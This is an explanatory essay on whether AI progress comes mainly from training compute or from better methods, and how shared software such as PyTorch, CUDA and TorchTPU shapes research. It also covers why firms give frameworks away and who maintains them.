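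The other improvement was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. With 100 times the compute, the older rule calls for a model about 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the newer one calls for increasing both tenfold. The two rules differ little for small training runs, but the gap widens as compute grows.

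Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this 3,360-fold efficiency gain, measured in doublings. Together they multiply efficiency by about 1,300, which is 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings.

The Transformer's measured advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one, but the factor of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, whereas GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation requires the curves to hold over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,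 which discusses an earlier version of the paper, calls this "heroically extrapolating".

Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the older estimate of 22,000, so the reconstruction doesn't rule out that estimate. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the gap. The factor of 3.7 was calculated on the assumption that developers followed each rule in turn.

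The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

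### Why large fleets gain more from the same idea

Two laboratories can gain very different amounts from the same paper if their training runs differ in size. Using an earlier version of the MIT figures, Forethought puts the gain from better methods at 21,400-fold for training runs that grew as they actually did, but at only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

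Credit cannot be divided cleanly between scale and methods when a method's benefit depends on scale. If a laboratory increases its compute 100-fold and adopts a method that is worth a factor of 2 in its old runs but 6 in its new ones, the extra factor of 3 depends on both the method and the added compute.

| What changes | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Only the compute | 100 times |
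| Only the method | 2 times |
| Both | 600 times |

The separate effects of the method and the chips multiply to 200. The remaining factor of 3 appears only when the laboratory has both, and experiments can't show which of them it comes from.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the usual formula for effective compute, C = A × T, is the wrong model, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They consider an extreme alternative in which better methods help only until A equals T, which caps effective compute at T². If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles effective compute from 50 to 100, but raising A to 20 adds nothing more unless T also grows.

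Large computing fleets may also help researchers find such methods. A method that makes little difference in a small test, or even does harm, may work very well at large scale, so a laboratory that can run only small tests may discard it. It may also keep a method that works only in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

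Even so, methods might have kept improving without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods for large runs precisely because their budgets were growing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for improvements that work at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve in efficiency by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would show a constant factor of 2, with no yearly improvement, compared with ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this distortion is small if companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months, as Davidson guesses they do. If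 compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so the value of an existing method would change little between comparisons.

Whether developers with few chips fall further behind depends partly on how one measures capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with a ceiling. For example, a large model might improve from 99% to 99.9% correct answers while a small one improves from 90% to 99%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, yet the small model still makes ten times as many mistakes. The large model would therefore keep its advantage on long tasks, in which one mistake can ruin the result.

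### A comparison of 809 models

Experiments on small networks can't show what drove the best commercial models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and explained them with a regression:

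ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on the release period and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and captures private techniques, data and engineering, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε captures whatever the other terms can't explain about a particular model, and β₀ is a constant.

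The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.7 for 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. They convert the other terms into compute by dividing by β. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024:

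10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

Reaching a late model's score with the early methods would thus have taken 7.5 times as much compute. Over roughly the same time, the top-scoring model's compute grew about 5,000-fold. That model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, at 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 in the last, at 84.6%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
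| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. The headline figure of 80–90% applies to the level of frontier performance, and the share of that level that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute rose from 77% to 88%.

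Methods matter much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and private techniques contributed about equally to that drop.

Microsoft used compute an estimated 60.5 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, which was the largest difference between developers. DeepSeek used it an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as that group. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show that they used compute more efficiently than the small developers did.

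Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of this gap probably reflects specialisation, since a model built for another purpose may do poorly on MMLU-Pro. Errors in the compute figures would also be counted as differences in efficiency.

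### How reliable is the 80–90%?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.AI. If the true figure were ten times lower and β stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the penalty specific to GPT-4.5 would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. They also repeated the analysis without such estimates. For DeepSeek V3, the best remaining model, compute still contributed about twice as much as shared progress (1.5 against 0.7).

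Another weakness is that β may be lower for large models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, it was 0.47. With that value, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5, and shared progress is a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. Sixty-one models are too few to settle the question, but frontier models are more like these than like the full set, which is mostly small models.

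Results also vary with the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute's share at the frontier was 73% and shared progress contributed a factor of 11. Neither test measures the long software tasks that models now carry out as agents.

Small models often learn from large ones, but the regression counts only the small model's own compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain is 33-fold, but someone starting with neither model would have to train both, using 103% of BERT's compute. Mertens and colleagues count such teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce". Microsoft's high factor may partly reflect this, because its small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. The problem matters less for the largest models, which usually have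 no stronger model to learn from.

The regression also can't measure the effect of a method that every model uses. Nearly all language models of this period are Transformers, so the data include no LSTMs for comparison at the same level of compute. Any advantage the Transformer gains as training runs get larger therefore counts as an effect of compute. So the finding that compute explains most frontier performance is compatible with the MIT experiments, in which much of the benefit of compute depended on having the right design.

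### How fast do methods improve?

Another way to compare the two causes is by how much training compute grows and methods improve each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Estimates of the improvement in methods vary far more widely.

At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's public recipes and text collections. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold expected if the separate gains multiplied. The models were too small to benefit much from scale-dependent designs. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room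 to learn from a broader mix. Patel and Han add that many design changes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, which a test at a fixed scale can't detect.

The high-end estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. Small models that learn from larger ones can speed up this kind of progress without advancing the frontier. The figure of 60 also depends on how much weight each capability level gets. Epoch AI reports a median of 16.

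| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction for 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical fit to published models | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60 times |

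Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of similar size measure quite different things, and that one of them measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

Since the growth rates multiply, their logarithms give each one's share. With methods improving threefold a year, compute contributes 59% of the growth in effective compute:

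ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 0.59

If methods improve tenfold, scale's share falls to 41%. Across Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold improvement, scale's share falls from 70% to 29%. These figures rest on the simple formula C = A × T, so the share for methods includes gains that would not have appeared without larger training runs.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their data did not include the compute that models use while answering. When they added these models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor.

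Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute would match the gain from training a model to reason. Epoch's researchers fitted a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the curve implied that reaching o1's score would require about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Results on mathematics, and for Anthropic's models, were broadly similar, with a central estimate of about ten times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

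Roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model write out more reasoning before it answers, a factor of about 3 each. Longer reasoning also takes more computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended reasoning, so the method moves part of the demand for chips from training to use. It brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked.

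OpenAI's GPT-5 was a clear case of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI applied more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training to a smaller model. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year. Mertens and colleagues' data end just before this change.

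Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains both. If so, part of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from a method that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. The evidence for this explanation is the timing of a few releases.

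How much reinforcement learning helps may depend on a model's scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with better pre-training reach a higher performance ceiling under reinforcement learning. The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and Forethought knows of no study that measures how the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning changes with scale.

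Companies now put more weight on methods in their own statements. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of recent gains to better algorithms, which can raise performance with the same compute or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

But a method that saves compute in the final training run may have taken a lot of compute to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles what researchers can do, progress speeds up 1.46-fold, or twofold if the company also doubles the chips for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together, and calculates that AI assistance then accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration,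 compared with METR's tentative 80%.

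## Does a common software stack also slow or narrow research?

A common software stack can speed up research while steering it towards ideas that suit the stack. Moving PyTorch code off Nvidia's chips has long been slow and expensive, which discourages unusual combinations of models and hardware. It is much less clear that AI would have advanced faster with more variety, because nobody can observe how the neglected ideas would have turned out.

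### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning, which for decades did not suit the chips and software available. By 1989 researchers had trained image-recognition networks with backpropagation, which frameworks now automate, but deep networks became widely accepted only after GPUs made them practical, around the time of AlexNet in 2012.

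Until then most researchers used ordinary processors (CPUs), which are slow at multiplying large tables of numbers because they handle instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. GPUs, built for graphics, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same job with a few GPUs.

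AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that appeared in 2009, as well as better chips. Hooker's example is good evidence that hardware can hold an idea back, but we can't tell from it how many years better chips would have saved.

Defenders of the favoured ideas can reply that these ideas also performed best. The Transformer suits GPUs because, unlike an LSTM, it processes all the tokens in a training text at once. But in the MIT experiments on the two designs, compute was measured in FLOP rather than hours, and the Transformer still needed far less of it to reach a low loss. So its lead can't come only from running faster on GPUs.

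This reply works for ideas that people have tested thoroughly. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers, but an idea that few people pursue never gets that attention. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We know that deep learning was delayed by decades only because it eventually succeeded, and an idea that never got suitable chips would leave no such evidence.

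Manufacturers can also adapt chips to new ideas. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write methods for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods that will still be in use when the chip comes out. In 2020 Hooker expected chips to support pruning, a technique that sets unneeded parameters to zero, but so far they do so only partly. Nvidia's H100 skips zeros only if they follow a fixed pattern, so researchers have to fit their pruning to the chip.

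### Speed and direction

A tool can change the direction of research without slowing anything down. Suppose a researcher can work on variations of the Transformer, each with a 2% chance of a breakthrough, or on unfamiliar models, each with a 10% chance. At first, any idea takes ten weeks to test. A new framework then cuts this to one week for the Transformer variations but not for the unfamiliar models.

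| In a 50-week year | Transformer variations | Unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| Without the framework | 5 tests, 0.1 expected breakthroughs | 5 tests, 0.5 expected breakthroughs |
| With the framework | 50 tests, 1.0 expected breakthroughs | 5 tests, 0.5 expected breakthroughs |

The researcher should choose the unfamiliar models without the framework but the Transformer with it. The framework doubles expected progress but stops work on the unfamiliar models, even though they are no harder to test than before.

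The narrowing becomes a problem if the Transformer variations start to run out. Once their chance of success falls below 1%, the researcher should switch back, but by then few people may know how to build the alternatives, and nobody will have written fast kernels for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the hardware lottery as double-edged for similar reasons. It suggests the field could commit to Transformers and neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word.

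### Moving code between chips

The losses from leaving the usual combination of chip and software are easier to measure. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested just over 60 functions from each of the three main frameworks on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3. They chose the most popular functions and a random selection of the rest, ran the frameworks' own tests of each function, and counted a function as failing if any of its tests failed.

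| Framework | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Functions slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The last column covers only functions that ran on both chips. In PyTorch, 81% of these were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Even among PyTorch's most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

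A long training run would probably slow down less than these tests suggest. One PyTorch sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. The TPU's compiler, XLA, may have to recompile a program when the size of its tables changes, and compilation can take up most of the time in such a short test. A run that repeats the same operation for weeks can reuse the compiled code. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests differ from ordinary training in this way.

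The failures are harder to dismiss, because a researcher who needs a missing function has to write a replacement or give up. But changing chips need not cause such failures, since nearly all of JAX's functions ran on both kinds of chip. Google designed JAX to work with the XLA compiler, whereas PyTorch's support for TPUs came later, in a separate library. A PyTorch user could have moved to TPUs by rewriting everything in JAX, but would have had to give up the models and tools others had written for PyTorch.

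Mince and colleagues conclude that this friction impedes innovation. Their data support the claim that the friction exists, but they tested functions rather than research projects, so they could not count the ideas people abandoned because of it.

### PyTorch and CUDA

PyTorch's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, grew gradually. Like its competitors, PyTorch relied on Nvidia's libraries for most of its arithmetic. Its users then wrote programs that send a model to a device named "cuda", and specialists wrote the fastest kernels, such as FlashAttention, for Nvidia's chips. Each step gave later developers a reason to support Nvidia first.

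Developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, still concentrate on Nvidia when a new model comes out, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an article from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Other chip makers contribute code to PyTorch, but they have to match years of work on Nvidia's version.

Switching to TPUs was difficult for PyTorch users under PyTorch/XLA, Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on the chips. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, recalls that users had to mark the parts of their code to compile, wait a long time for compilation, and do without eager execution. Eager execution was the feature that had attracted many researchers to PyTorch. The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* quotes Google engineer Lee Howes as saying that using TPUs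 through PyTorch "has always been difficult."

Even after code runs, making it run fast can take a lot of work. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers spent hundreds of hours making one large model run fast on TPUs with Google's newer software. That time is easily justified for a company that serves the model on thousands of chips, but not for a university group testing an unusual idea on eight.

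### TorchTPU

The newer software is TorchTPU, which Google developed with Meta's PyTorch team. Google announced it on 7 April 2026, had it in private beta in early September and released the code on 20 October. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, similar software for its Trainium chips, at about the same time.

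In the simplest case, a user changes "cuda" to "tpu" in the line that chooses the device. Operations then run eagerly, as they do on a GPU. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes another mode that fuses operations as they arrive, which makes eager programs 50% to more than 100% faster. For full speed, users can still compile the whole model with XLA.

Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations and runs the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. That is a great improvement on 2023, but it's unclear how much of the old difficulty remains, because popular models share most of their operations. Mince and colleagues also sampled rare functions, which matter more to researchers trying new ideas. Repeating their test on TorchTPU would give a fairer comparison.

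Google's own training figures for TorchTPU are good. According to the Chinese trade report 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), it reached up to 52% utilisation on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and training speed rose nearly in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. In November, Google (2026) announced ten results on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. Entrants choose their own software, so the TPU results may not have used TorchTPU.

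Outside tests have concentrated on serving finished models. In September Ibarra and colleagues used TorchTPU to run Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on Google's Ironwood TPU. At the most favourable setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200, mostly because it costs less:

1.50 ≈ 1.05 (more tokens per chip) × 1.43 (lower cost per chip-hour)

Nvidia's chips were faster in most of the other comparisons of raw speed. They also kept the lead when using 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood doesn't support directly and which slightly reduce answer quality. SemiAnalysis calls these the first third-party results, but it is helping to optimise the TPU software.

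*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) followed up in November by testing four models on long tasks as agents. Running GLM-5.2 in 8-bit numbers, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three rival chips over a wide range of speeds, though Nvidia's 4-bit version was still better value. Running Muse Spark Open, which its developers had designed around GPUs, Ironwood was only competitive.

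These results suggest that a company can now serve some popular models on TPUs without paying more. They are weaker evidence about research, because engineers had already tuned the software for those models. A researcher needs a new design to run reasonably well before anyone has tuned the software for it.

### How a chip shapes a model

Better software can't remove the differences between chips. Basile and colleagues give the example of attention heads, which each describe a token with a short list of numbers. Many PyTorch models fix the length of this list at 64, but TPUs work best at 128 or 256.

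Ironwood multiplies tables on a grid of arithmetic units 256 wide. If a head has only 64 numbers, the compiler fills the remaining 192 places with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too:

64 / 256 = 25%

With a head size of 64, the two main multiplications in attention can therefore reach at most a quarter of the chip's peak speed. The limit rises to half at a head size of 128, and only a head size of 256 fills the grid. GPUs divide tables into much smaller blocks, so according to Ibarra and colleagues they lose almost no speed at a head size of 64.

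A model that divides 4,096 numbers per token among its heads can have 64 heads of size 64 or 16 heads of size 256. With the larger size, it has fewer heads and can apply fewer separate patterns of attention in each layer. Developers with GPUs can pick whichever design scores best, while developers with TPUs have to weigh the score against speed. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on Nvidia chips with a head size of 64, so anyone who runs it on Ironwood has to use that size too.

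This effect on the direction of research is clear but small, since every option is still a Transformer. Hooker describes a larger effect on capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that groups artificial neurons and decides where to send each group's output. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which work best on large multiplications. Nobody knows whether they would have become competitive with better support.

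Some models still use unusual designs. Qwen3.5 replaces standard attention in part of the model with Gated DeltaNet, which updates a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Engineers wrote special TPU kernels for it, and one redesign made them 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast. AI agents that write kernels should make it easier to test new ideas fairly, although they can't change the width of the grid on a chip.

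### Did good tools draw researchers to deep learning?

The hardware lottery also applies to software. Hooker writes that until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic. Neural networks were awkward to write in these languages, and Hooker argues that this helped keep most researchers on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules.

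Deep-learning frameworks could now steer researchers toward neural networks and away from rule-based systems. Their automatic differentiation works well when a small change in a parameter slightly changes the loss. It is little help with a rule such as "if it has feathers, it is a bird", which either applies or doesn't. A student who knows PyTorch can build a neural network in an afternoon but needs other tools to build a system of rules.

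The order of events suggests that tools were not the main thing that drew people to deep learning. Torch and Theano were available for years before AlexNet's victory in 2012, but the rush into deep learning began only after that victory. When Google and Facebook released their frameworks, they were investing in a method that already worked.

The frameworks probably strengthened the trend after that. In Rock's data, deep-learning skills spread much faster around the release of TensorFlow. That doesn't show that people abandoned other approaches, since many of those who learned the skills may not have worked on AI before. Some rival methods also had good free tools, such as scikit-learn, which remains popular for tabular data. Deep learning took over in language and images, where its performance advantage was largest.

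### Is corporate research narrower?

Companies could narrow research more directly through the topics they choose. Mince and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of AI papers by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, which found that research involving the private sector tends to be less diverse and more influential than academic research.

The software stack probably doesn't explain why corporate research is narrower than academic research, because universities use the same free frameworks, such as PyTorch. Companies also have products to improve and own the chips to pursue methods that pay off only in large training runs, which could explain the difference. A common stack might still have narrowed research in both groups, but comparing them can't show whether it did.

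When a company publishes a model and its code, an academic group can build on them within days. This speeds up the group's work but also pulls it towards the company's topics, because an approach that companies ignore comes with neither. Free software doesn't give the group a large number of chips. If a neglected idea works only at a scale that the group can't afford, the group couldn't show that it works even if every framework ran on every chip.

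## Why do firms give frameworks away, and who maintains them?

Firms give frameworks away because a popular framework can help the businesses they earn money from, such as advertising, cloud computing or chips. The owner still does most of the work on the framework. Meta had committed hundreds of engineers to PyTorch by September 2022, when it handed the project to a non-profit foundation. Chip makers then contributed more, but the total amount of work hardly changed.

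### What the owner gains

Google and Facebook probably gave up little income by releasing their frameworks. Theano and Torch were already free, so few researchers would have paid for a replacement.

A firm that gives its framework away gets outside research in a form it can use immediately. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Meta's shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had "been very valuable for us" for this reason. Meta's engineers can try a university group's PyTorch code without rewriting it for another framework.

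A free framework also helps with recruitment, since people who learned PyTorch at university need less training at Meta. Yue and Nagle suggest in *Igniting Innovation* (2025) that PyTorch's reputation may also let Meta hire talented engineers for lower pay, though they note that evidence for this is scarce. Rock's study of TensorFlow's release doesn't resolve the question because it excluded Google, which developed TensorFlow.

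For companies that sell chips or cloud computing, the framework is a complement, a product that customers use together with theirs. If a customer will spend at most $1,000 on training a model, a $200 framework leaves $800 for computing, while a free one leaves the full $1,000. Nvidia had another reason to work on PyTorch early. Until March 2021, PyTorch fully supported only Nvidia's GPUs, so each new PyTorch user was a likely Nvidia customer. Cloud companies are still joining the PyTorch Foundation. Lagonsin (2026), in *PyTorch Foundation adds nine members, including Shopify*, reports that Nebius and Nscale, which both rent out AI chips, took top-tier memberships in October 2026.

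The same companies are less willing to give away their best models, which they can sell. Habibi found that for each additional ten points by which a language model led the best open one on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10–11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Habibi's theory also predicts that medium-sized firms will share the most, because a firm with few products has little use for outside improvements and a firm that dominates the market can make most of them itself.

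### Reasons for donating a project

Some companies go further than releasing their code and also give up control of it. Osborne studied 43 AI projects that companies donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire about the reasons for donating.

| Reason for donating | Maintainers who called it important |
|---|---|
| New contributors | 16 of 16 |
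| Wider adoption | 14 |
| The foundation's services, such as marketing | 14 |
| Shared governance | 13 |
| The company's reputation | 12 |
| Faster development | 11 |
| Influence over industry standards | 10 |

Most respondents endorsed every reason, so the ranking is weak evidence of which ones were decisive, and the interviews are more informative. One maintainer of Kedro, a consultancy's data-science tool, recalled clients asking what would happen to the software if the team disappeared. The maintainer of Ludwig, a deep-learning tool from Uber, donated it so it would survive his departure. He also said companies avoid contributing to a possible competitor's project. In about six of the 16 cases, developers rather than managers had pushed for the donation.

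PyTorch's maintainers did not answer the questionnaire. Some interviewees from other projects thought Meta wanted to put an end to TensorFlow, and one called its donation of PyTorch "a death knell" for TensorFlow, but they were guessing. Osborne was also a research contractor for the Linux Foundation, which may have made maintainers more willing to talk and less willing to criticise.

### Who does the work

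Yue and Nagle counted every commit (a change to the code) and every issue (a bug report or a request) in PyTorch from the project's public release until 2024.

| Source | Share of commits | Share of issues | People who filed issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 71% | 53% | 1,191 |
| Other companies | 18% | 15% | 721 |
| Everyone else | 11% | 32% | 20,949 |

Meta's true share of commits may be higher, because some of its employees use personal email addresses. TensorFlow depends even more on Google, whose employees made 83,478 commits to it from April 2020 to September 2023. The next company, Intel, made 2,280. OpenAI, which trains its models with PyTorch, made 41 commits to PyTorch in the same period, but it separately released Triton, which PyTorch's compiler now relies on.

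Even within the owner's staff, a few people do much of the work. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) finds that, among developers with at least five commits, 43 people made half the commits to PyTorch, 78 made half of those to TensorFlow, and five made half of those to Hugging Face's Transformers library.

### The hold-up problem

A company that writes code for another company's framework takes a risk that economists call the hold-up problem. Once it has paid for work that is useful only with that framework, the framework's owner can change the terms.

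The fear that Meta will drop PyTorch's support for a chip can deter the chip's maker from investing in that support, even if Meta never drops a chip. Suppose a chip maker can spend $10 million to make its chip run PyTorch, and will earn $15 million from extra sales if PyTorch keeps supporting the chip. If it sees a 40% chance that Meta will drop the support, the expected return is $9 million and the chip maker won't invest. If the chance is 10%, the expected return is $13.5 million and the work is worth doing.

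An open-source licence only partly solves this. The chip maker could keep its own copy of PyTorch, but it would have to update the copy with every release and persuade people to install it. Companies that use PyTorch in their products face less risk, because they rely on commands that all users share and that Meta has little reason to change.

If hold-up was keeping firms away, moving PyTorch to a neutral owner should have attracted chip makers more than other companies. The move put a board in charge of high-level decisions, and Meta sat on it with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Day-to-day technical work stayed as it was. Meta promised that the code and the way developers worked would not change, and in July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to a change. But Meta could no longer decide alone to stop supporting a rival's chip, and according to the Linux Foundation,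 support for different chips was one of the concerns members brought to the board.

### What changed after the move

Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and recorded whether each was active each month. Some future board members knew of the plan before the announcement in September 2022, so the study treats April to September 2022 as a transition period.

Yue and Nagle report that contributors from outside companies became 25.7% more likely to take part. That figure divides the increase by the later level. Their estimates put the average chance of being active in a given month at 11.16% before the transition and 15.03% after the announcement, which is a rise of about 35% by the usual calculation:

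(15.03 − 11.16) / 11.16 ≈ 0.35

Measured against people with no known company, the increase was statistically significant during the transition but not afterwards, when the data were noisier.

The rise came entirely from chip makers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months after the announcement, and the resulting boom could have led chip makers to put more work into any framework. To check whether PyTorch's new governance was the reason for the rise, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. The table gives the chance of being active in a given month, calculated from their estimates, and leaves out Meta's staff for PyTorch and Google's for TensorFlow.

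| Contributors | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, PyTorch | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 |
| Other companies, PyTorch | 12.3% | 10.4% | −1.9 |
| Chip makers, TensorFlow | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 |
| Other companies, TensorFlow | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 |

Chip makers gained 11.6 points relative to other companies on PyTorch and 1.8 points on TensorFlow. They gained on TensorFlow because everyone was leaving and chip makers left more slowly. The 9.8-point difference between the two gains is the estimated effect of the move.

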